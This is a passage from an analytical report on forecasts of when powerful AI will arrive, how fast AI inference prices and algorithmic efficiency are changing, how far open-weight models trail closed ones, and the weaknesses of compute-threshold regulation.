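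All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each forecaster guessed the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Another member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

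#### The November 2026 revision

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3x to 3x), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

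They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x estimate, the median date was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029, so the faster measured pace moved the date almost two years earlier. The date moved later again when they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026.

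In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist disputes that AI-driven research explains the faster rise in Anthropic's index scores. Scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which could be the same one-time change reaching a second company.

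If so, progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further. This weakens the case for February 2027 more than the case for late 2027. Lifland and colleagues still forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 when they assumed no further acceleration and extended the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line. A forecaster who expects a much later date has to argue that the recent rate is temporary or that the remaining distance is larger than these measures suggest.

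### Whether effective compute measures the distance

The waiting-time formula assumes that a single number can describe how far AI has to go, but effective compute depends on which measure of capability a forecaster chooses. AI Futures Project acknowledges that treating training compute as the only thing that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Loss is a natural alternative because it reflects gains from both larger training runs and better algorithms. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* released the company's internal loss figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. Below 0.8, models became far better at mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

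This is a serious problem for any estimate of G. Even a lab that could predict its next model's loss exactly would not know whether that loss was low enough for powerful AI.

Loss also misses some progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, a drop matching the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years. Yet reasoning models, which could do far more than GPT-4, arrived during this period. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning.

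Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a drop like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take six months. The rate may not last, so extending it could make powerful AI look closer than it is. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the speedup may reflect a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. A backlog runs out, and a few months of data are not enough to distinguish it from a lasting acceleration.

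AI may also have further to go on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. According to the essay, benchmarks favor tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier.

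If messy work always needed ten times as much effective compute as the benchmarks do, the delay would be about ten months at c = 5 and a = 3, and almost six years at c = 1.3 and a = 1.15. A widening gap would be harder to close, because each tenfold increase in effective compute would add less real-world ability than the benchmarks show.

#### If the present kind of model cannot get there

Some researchers think no amount of effective compute would be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that predicting text doesn't teach it enough about this. On this view, G is infinite for the present kind of model, and the arrival date depends on when someone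 invents a different kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made a related criticism of Cotra's report but reached the opposite conclusion about timing. He expected a new approach to AI to make calculations about the old one irrelevant, much as engineers in 1920 could build aircraft that nobody could have built in 1900 at any price. He thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method first.

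Astral Codex Ten judged that no such shift had happened by 2026, and measured progress had mostly followed predictable trends. The abilities that OpenAI reports at lower levels of loss are also evidence against a nearby ceiling. But they don't show that the remaining abilities will emerge in the same way, especially those that involve long projects with no clear measure of success.

A forecaster can allow for this doubt without settling it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the present kind of model will never lead to powerful AI and that no replacement arrives for a long time. The overall forecast then reaches 50% only when the original forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This would move the Direct Approach's median from 2029 to sometime after 2030, and it could delay the median of a forecast with a longer tail by decades.

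### Where forecasts stand

Forecasters still disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to what this report means by powerful AI, will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

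These forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the less demanding Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, agrees that dates should move earlier, but not this far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

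In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported much later dates from a survey that spring. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Both medians are conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving before 2100. The survey's definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus and survey forecasts both came before METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

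The next table shows how much effective compute would grow between late 2026 and each of these dates at different efficiency rates, if physical compute grows 5x a year for three years and 1.3x a year after that.

| Forecast date | Growth at 1.15x a year | Growth at 1.68x a year | Growth at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 6x | 8x | 15x |
| Late 2032 (Metaculus) | 630x | 6,200x | 200,000x |
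| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁶ |

By late 2027, the fastest and slowest rates of efficiency gain would produce less than a threefold difference in effective compute. A forecast of powerful AI by then depends on whether the acceleration of 2026 is real and continues for another year. If that forecast is right, decades of further efficiency gains would come after powerful AI had arrived, so they could affect its cost and spread but not its date.

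By 2032, the efficiency gains projected from the different rates differ by a factor of about 300, enough to move the arrival of powerful AI by several years. For only a few years after that, the arrival date depends on whether efficiency keeps improving once spending slows.

By 2050, the fastest and slowest rates would produce efficiency gains that differ by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so the long-run rate could determine whether powerful AI arrives by then. If powerful AI needs 10⁹ times today's effective compute, it would arrive well before 2050 if efficiency grows 3x a year, shortly before 2050 at 1.68x, and in the late 2060s at 1.15x. A forecast of 2050 that assumes a large compute requirement therefore relies on efficiency gains that last for decades. An expert might also choose 2050 for other reasons, such as doubts about the present kind of model or about AI's ability to do every occupation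 well.

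## What powerful AI services would cost

The compute needed to train powerful AI is only part of what its services would cost. Running the system also costs money for every token it processes, and a task can take anything from a few hundred tokens to many millions. Over the system's lifetime, the average cost of a completed task is

T/n + (p × k)/s

T is the training cost, n is the number of tasks the system completes, p is the cost per token, k is the number of tokens in one attempt, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The formula assumes that the user can spot a failure for free and try again.

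Suppose training a system costs $10 billion and the system completes a billion tasks. Training then adds $10 to the cost of each task. If a million tokens cost $10, each attempt uses 5 million tokens, and half of all attempts succeed, running the system adds $100 per completed task. A tenfold fall in the token price would cut the running cost to $10 per completed task, unless a newer version also used ten times as many tokens.

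Token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, as coding agents show. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the agents' costs at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. At the lowest thinking effort, 90% of the tokens were text that the provider had already processed and stored, which made up only 27% of the bill. The agents' own output made up 54% of the bill, though it was under 4% of the tokens.

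The cost of a solved task also depends on the success rate. On one task, agents that received only the raw bug report succeeded 47% of the time at the lowest effort setting and 99% at higher settings. The lowest setting is therefore cheaper per solved task only if an attempt costs less than about half as much as one at the higher settings.

### How training gains carry over to running costs

Hernandez and Brown measured training compute because they were more interested in which systems people could build than in what those systems cost to run. Their image experiment still gives some early figures for the computation needed to run a trained network. EfficientNet-b0 took 44 times less compute to train than AlexNet but only halved the operations per image, because most of the training reduction came from fewer passes through the training pictures, which doesn't reduce the computation needed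 to use the finished network. ShuffleNet needed 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet after five years, a halving about every two years.

These figures probably understate the possible reduction in computation. The later networks could go on to exceed AlexNet's accuracy, so a smaller version might have matched AlexNet with even fewer operations.

As a rough rule for language models, *The Price of Progress* takes the compute needed to run a model to be proportional to its number of parameters, and the number of parameters to be proportional to the square root of its training compute. If better algorithms cut the training compute for some ability 100-fold, the new model would have about a tenth of the parameters and take about a tenth of the compute to run. By this rule, if training efficiency improves 10x a year, inference efficiency improves about 3.2x a year, and if training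 compute halves every 16 months, inference compute halves every 32 months.

Developers can beat the rule by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla study recommended. This wastes training compute but produces a capable model that is cheap to run. In November 2024, the venture capital firm a16z named this as a major reason for falling prices. Distillation also produces small, capable models, and Byrnes thinks it explains much of the price fall.

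Mixtures of experts also reduce running costs, because they use only part of the network for each token. In the data behind *The Price of Progress*, they offer the best value among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) at moderate and high levels of performance. Dense models are better value at the lowest levels, perhaps because very small experts don't work well. However, a mixture of experts has to keep all its parameters in memory, including the ones it isn't using. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the saving in dollars can be smaller than the saving in operations.

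Better serving software can cut costs without any change to the model. A server can handle many requests together and read the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. It can also store text it has already processed, as in the coding example. Measures of training efficiency don't include these savings.

### Prices for a fixed level of performance

The estimates with the fastest price declines come from Epoch AI, which used six benchmarks and data up to February 2025. For each record score on a benchmark, Epoch AI looked for later models that matched it at a new lowest price, then fitted a line to their prices on a logarithmic scale. Each model's price was an average of its input and output token prices, weighted three to one toward input.

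Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200.

One of these trends starts with GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
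| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold a year, but the price fell 288-fold in the first 14 months and hardly at all in the next seven, although the last model was much better than the one before it. In addition, the test is multiple choice with four options, so a score of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a cheap model that reaches it may be a poor substitute for GPT-4 in other work.

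*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running an entire benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model uses by the lowest price any provider charged for that model between April 2024 and November 2025. It then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
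|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | too few models | too few models |

An annual fall of less than 1x is a rise, so the software result is very uncertain. It covers only 13 data points.

The last two columns show how the researchers estimated algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Hardware costs for a given performance fell by 30% a year, so the researchers divided the remaining trend by 1.43. The resulting estimate includes gains from better data, distillation and serving software as well as better model designs.

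This method attributes the difference between open-weight models and the full sample to competition, which would have cut prices by 2.5x a year in mathematics but only 1.2x in science. Some of that difference could be technical progress that developers of closed models did not share. The 3x figure also applies only to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost fell by 1.9x a year in mathematics and rose slightly in science.

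#### Why the two studies disagree

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for its lower estimates. It counts tokens, it leaves out the years before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it has almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The token count probably matters less than it seems. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they use so many more tokens, and it checked six of its trends against the cost of running the full benchmark. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the price fell 400x a year per token and 200x a year for the full benchmark. The difference in dates is also a doubtful explanation, since Epoch AI found the fastest falls after January 2024. The number of models is a better explanation, because Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four data points, and a single cheap model can change such a trend a great deal.

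How fast costs fall also depends on how new the capability is. Epoch AI starts each trend at a record score, when the only model that can reach it is usually expensive. *The Price of Progress* combines new and old capabilities in its main estimates. In its science results split by score, costs fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. Mixed-integer solvers also sped up most on problems that had only just become solvable.

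### Prices across the whole market

Most buyers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how prices changed across the market from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Zhu used a hedonic index, which relates price to quality in each month and tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. Economists have long used such indices for computers.

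From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7x (95% interval: 1.1x to 2.4x). The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. All the fall came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

| What the study measures | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest token price for a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2021 to early 2025 | median 50x |
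| Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score (*The Price of Progress*) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 12x |
| Typical token price at a given capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x |
| Cheapest token price above a fixed capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6x or 2.3x |
| List price of the same model over time (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07x |

Looking at the cheapest models doesn't close the gap, since Zhu finds a price fall of only 1.6x for models above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3x for those above the cutoff for the top quarter. The later period may explain part of the gap. In Zhu's main index, half of the fall came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, also reports fairly slow rates, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9x a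 year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (1.6x a year).

The models people choose could matter even more. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that the price of a given capability fell 7x a year, or about 22x after weighting models by usage. These figures cover one marketplace and use a different form of the index, so they may not apply to the whole market. But they suggest that an average over every model on sale can miss much of what buyers save.

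Zhu's result also depends on how accurately benchmarks measure capability. Six of the ten tests that link older and newer models showed signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Leaving out those six tests barely changed the ranking of the models but cut the estimated fall to between 1.4x and 1.5x a year, because the index depends on the distances between models, which can shrink while the ranking stays the same.

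These prices are per token. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task, but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. A 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman for Epoch AI, which Zhu cites, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13x a year since 2023. That estimate uses the cheapest combination of model and reasoning setting for each level of performance. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in those combinations, so they can't confirm or refute it.

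### The newest models cost more to run

Old capabilities have become cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen. The November 2025 version of *The Price of Progress* described this cost as flat or rising. The March 2026 revision estimates that it rises 3x to 18x a year because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

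Part of the recent progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more. To estimate how much, the researchers compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a constant running cost. Among the best-value models, science scores improved about half as fast when the cost stayed the same. In mathematics and software, the rate fell by less than a fifth, possibly because developers improved these skills through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

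The share for science is uncertain. When the researchers used only the seven models that had set records, allowing for cost made no difference.

### A task that first costs $1,000

Suppose it costs $1,000 to have the first powerful AI do a task, such as a thorough review of a complex contract. The table shows what the same task would cost later if the price fell at a constant rate.

| Rate of fall | Price after 5 years | Time until the task costs $1 |
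|---|---|---|
| 2x every 5 years | $500 | 50 years |
| 2x every 16 months | $74 | 13 years |
| 3x a year | $4 | 6 years |
| 5x a year | $0.32 | 4 years |
| 10x a year | $0.01 | 3 years |

Zhu's market-wide rate of 1.7x a year, which measures prices, is close to the rate implied by training compute requirements halving every 16 months. If training requirements do halve that often and only the square root of the gain carries over to inference, better algorithms alone would take 27 years to bring the price down to $1.

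Cheaper hardware would make the price fall faster. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and hardware costs fall by 30% a year, the price falls by a factor of about 4.3 each year and reaches $1 in less than five years.

For many buyers, AI becomes worth paying for much earlier. If a person would do the same work for $500, AI becomes cheaper after about eight months at 3x a year, or after five years at the slowest rate. A buyer who needs the work done overnight may pay AI's initial price of $1,000.

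### What could slow or stop the fall

#### Margins

Competition can lower a price only until it reaches the cost of supply. If a company charges four times what a service costs to run, rivals can force a fourfold cut, but they can't do it again the next year. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of getting middling science scores dropped suddenly, except among open-weight models, and interprets this as a sign of competition. Epoch AI looked for but found no clear evidence that falling profit margins had driven its price trends. If competition caused much of the recent fall, projecting that fall decades ahead would be a mistake.

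#### Chips

Hardware has improved steadily. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it performs about 200 times as well. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of roughly 1.5x a year. Nvidia earns a relatively high margin, so stronger competition could give buyers a further one-time saving.

A shortage would have the opposite effect. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When capacity is scarce, a provider has no reason to cut prices as its running costs fall, because it can already sell everything it produces. This could help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, though Zhu did not test this explanation.

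#### Energy

An operation can't cost less than the electricity it uses, but better algorithms can still lower the cost of a task by using fewer operations. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which efficiency per unit of energy rose 3.1x between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8x a year, slower than the 3x a year the paper compares it with. If chips became much cheaper while electricity did not, electricity would make up a growing share of the price, and the rate of algorithmic improvement would matter most.

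#### Longer reasoning and human checks

Cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of a service much if it uses more of them. A provider may find it profitable to let a model reason for longer, try several solutions and check its own work. A buyer with a fixed task can refuse the extra reasoning once the result is good enough, but that is harder when nobody can easily tell whether it is.

Some costs don't depend on AI. If a professional who earns $80 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking each result, the task can't cost less than $20, no matter how cheap the model becomes.

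### Why total spending can rise

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect. If the price of an AI task falls tenfold and people buy five times as many tasks, total spending halves, but if they buy thirty times as many, it triples.

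*The Harness Effect* (2026) applies this argument to tokens. Cheaper tokens encourage users to run more tasks and developers to use more tokens on each one. The paper calls it "token maxing" when each new release of a product uses more tokens and gets less quality from the extra ones than from the earlier ones. Suppose one version of an agent uses a million tokens per task and scores 60%, and the next uses two million and scores 66%. The second million adds only a tenth as much to the score as the first. A team that competes on scores may still choose the new version, even though its company pays twice as much per task.

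Spending on AI compute has grown even though prices have fallen. The world's computing capacity is growing 3.3x a year while chips improve only 1.5x a year, so investment in that capacity must be growing about 2.2x a year. The labs' own use has risen too. For example, OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding has surged.

These figures don't prove a rebound. Better models would have attracted more use even at constant prices, and companies are also building capacity for demand they only expect. Spending at the frontier has room to grow, since the leading labs still used less than half of all AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If demand grows faster than chipmakers can expand production, chip prices will rise and cancel part of the efficiency gain.

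Greater use does lower the training cost per task. In the first example, training added $10 to each of a billion tasks. If running a task cost $1, training would account for most of the total. With 100 billion tasks, training would add ten cents to each.

### Whether high running costs will last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the move to reasoning models will impose a significant and lasting economic burden. A developer can spread the cost of a training run over everyone who uses the model, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Ord also argues that further gains from reinforcement learning need very large increases in compute, which would make it hard for developers to avoid the burden through better training.

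Epoch AI published a reply that accepts much of this analysis but makes two objections. First, the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so high costs may not last. Second, there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and its efficiency has probably improved substantially since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

The gu-log blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays a comparison between two models. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens at a high reasoning setting to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 achieved the same score with 5 million tokens at a low setting. That is almost 90% fewer tokens in eight months, although the dollar saving would be smaller if the newer model cost more per token.

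The evidence on prices supports Epoch AI's view that any fixed capability gets cheaper and Ord's view that the newest capabilities get more expensive. Suppose frontier costs rise 3x a year while the cost of an existing capability falls 5x a year. After three years, a task at the new frontier would cost 27 times what a frontier task costs today, and today's frontier task would cost 1/125 of its current price. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* also describes how spending more buys better performance while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper.

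Frontier costs can't rise that fast for long. At 3x a year, a $1,000 task would cost $59 million within ten years, and few tasks are worth that much. For most work, further improvements in quality also eventually add little value. Once AI can review a contract as well as the best lawyers, most buyers would rather pay less for the same review than pay more for a slightly better one. Scientific research and financial trading may be exceptions, because being slightly ahead of everyone else can be worth a lot.

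Ord's concern is therefore most serious for the first years of powerful AI. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the AI policy research center GovAI, warns that greater reliance on inference could make the first human-level systems more expensive and reduce how many copies a developer can run at once. If each copy needed ten times as much compute, the same data center could run only a tenth as many. The first powerful AI might then be too expensive for most work, even if it could do that work well.

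### What a buyer would see

A powerful AI service would be expensive at first, and its price might not fall for months. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model. Zhu found that the same models' list prices fell by only about 7% a year, while large savings came in the few months when strong, cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 nano went on sale. Buyers would have to switch models to get those savings, and test whether the cheaper one could do the work.

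The first cheap alternatives could come soon, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the price of the $1,000 task fell 5x to 10x each year for two years, the task would then cost $10 to $40. If the decline then slowed to 2x every 16 months, the task would cost roughly $2 to $8 five years after launch.

By then, the original developer would probably be selling a more capable system for $1,000 a task or more. A company that kept buying the old service could cut its bill by more than 99% for the same amount of work. One that always bought the newest service, or found a thousand new uses for the old one, could spend more than it did at the start.

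## Who could train and run powerful AI

Someone who buys an AI service depends on its developer, who can raise the price, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Training an equally capable model, or downloading one and running it privately, avoids that dependence. Rising efficiency should let more people do this, but it also helps the developers who are already ahead.

### Access and performance

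Each year, a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment yields more performance each year, so the largest developers can build more capable systems too.

Their example has three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a business with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular ability. As efficiency improves, the company is the first to train one, followed by the business and finally the individual. By then, the company's newest models can do much more.

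The individual's wait depends on the gap in spending. Suppose the company spends 1,000 times as much as the individual and neither budget changes. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the individual reaches the company's present level after ln 1,000 / ln *a* years. That is about 13 years at 1.68x a year, 6 at 3x and 3 at 10x. At the end, the company still has 1,000 times as much effective compute as the individual.

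In practice, leading AI companies' budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the company's spending grows 2.5x a year, the individual's stays flat, and efficiency improves 3x a year, each year's new capabilities take ten months longer to reach the individual than the previous year's.

Leaders can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data, but almost none for GPT-4. A small developer can't benefit from a secret method until someone leaks it or finds it independently.

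The lead that a large budget gives a developer matters less once a task has little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a huge budget now buys almost no advantage on that task.

### From 10,000 chips to less than one

Scher and Thiergart (2024) illustrate the access effect in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If training a model took 10,000 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) in 2022, an efficiency gain of 3x a year would reduce that to about 1,000 in 2024. The table extends their example to ten years and adds other rates of gain, assuming the same chips and training time.

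| Rate of efficiency gain | H100s needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x every 5 years | 7,600 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 2x every 16 months | 3,500 | 740 | 55 |
| 3x a year | 1,100 | 41 | 0.2 |
| 10x a year | 100 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a training run that once needed a large company's data center would fit on a few servers after five years, and on a fraction of one chip after ten. Scher and Thiergart also expect the computation a dollar buys to grow 1.3x a year, which would cut the cost by a further factor of 14 over the decade.

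This extension is plausible for the first few years but doubtful for the last few. If the original training run lasted 100 days and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it took about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the model could do most human cognitive work. If the compute needed to match it fell 3x a year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning, in just over three years, and the low estimate of 10²² FLOP in about seven and a half.

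The brain is an uncertain benchmark, so progress might continue past that point. But the history of solvers suggests that the fastest gains come soon after a capability first appears. Some past gains also came from distillation, which helps only developers who can get a stronger model's outputs.

### How far open models are behind

Most people won't need to train powerful AI if they can download it. The delay that matters to them is how long a capability takes to reach an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one.

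Epoch AI measured this delay on its capabilities index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index to measure how much earlier a closed model had reached an open model's score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* using 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks. One of the longer attacks, on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so they are easier targets than a well-protected company.

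Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further comparisons, including one by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. A copy of their findings on Longterm Wiki specifies a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500.

| Comparison | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months |
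| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index, for the open model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network, for GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
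| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Best models that run on one consumer card | 6 to 12 months |

The real delays are probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers are also more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which makes the delay in the consumer-card result look shorter. And closed labs don't always release their best models.

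When the best models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. When the two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

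Efficiency gains don't fully explain why open models follow so quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. If efficiency improved 3x a year, an elevenfold saving would take more than two years. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but catch-up progress, which can include distillation, is probably faster than 3x a year.

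The delay also depends on whether companies release their models openly. Better algorithms make it cheaper to build a model near the frontier, but developers don't have to release it. If the few companies behind the best open models stopped releasing them, everyone else would have to wait until they could afford to train their own.

### Rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both used training compute thresholds to identify models that might need closer oversight. Compute is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as efficiency improves, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

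Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

The rule would cover GPT-4 but miss two models that score at least 20 points higher. To keep covering every model above a given level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10²² after five years and 1.7 × 10²⁰ after ten. That is close to the 10²⁰ FLOP that Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so the rule would start to cover small scientific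 projects.

Scher and Thiergart point out that a regulator who cares only about the most capable models of the day may need to watch only the developers with the most compute, since the performance effect tends to keep them ahead. That works for dangers that first appear at the frontier, but it doesn't stop a model that can help make a biological weapon from spreading after better models have overtaken it.

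Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from using more compute to produce each answer. Regulators could instead test models' abilities, but a test may miss a dangerous ability that users discover only after release.

### When control through compute could fail

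In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers.

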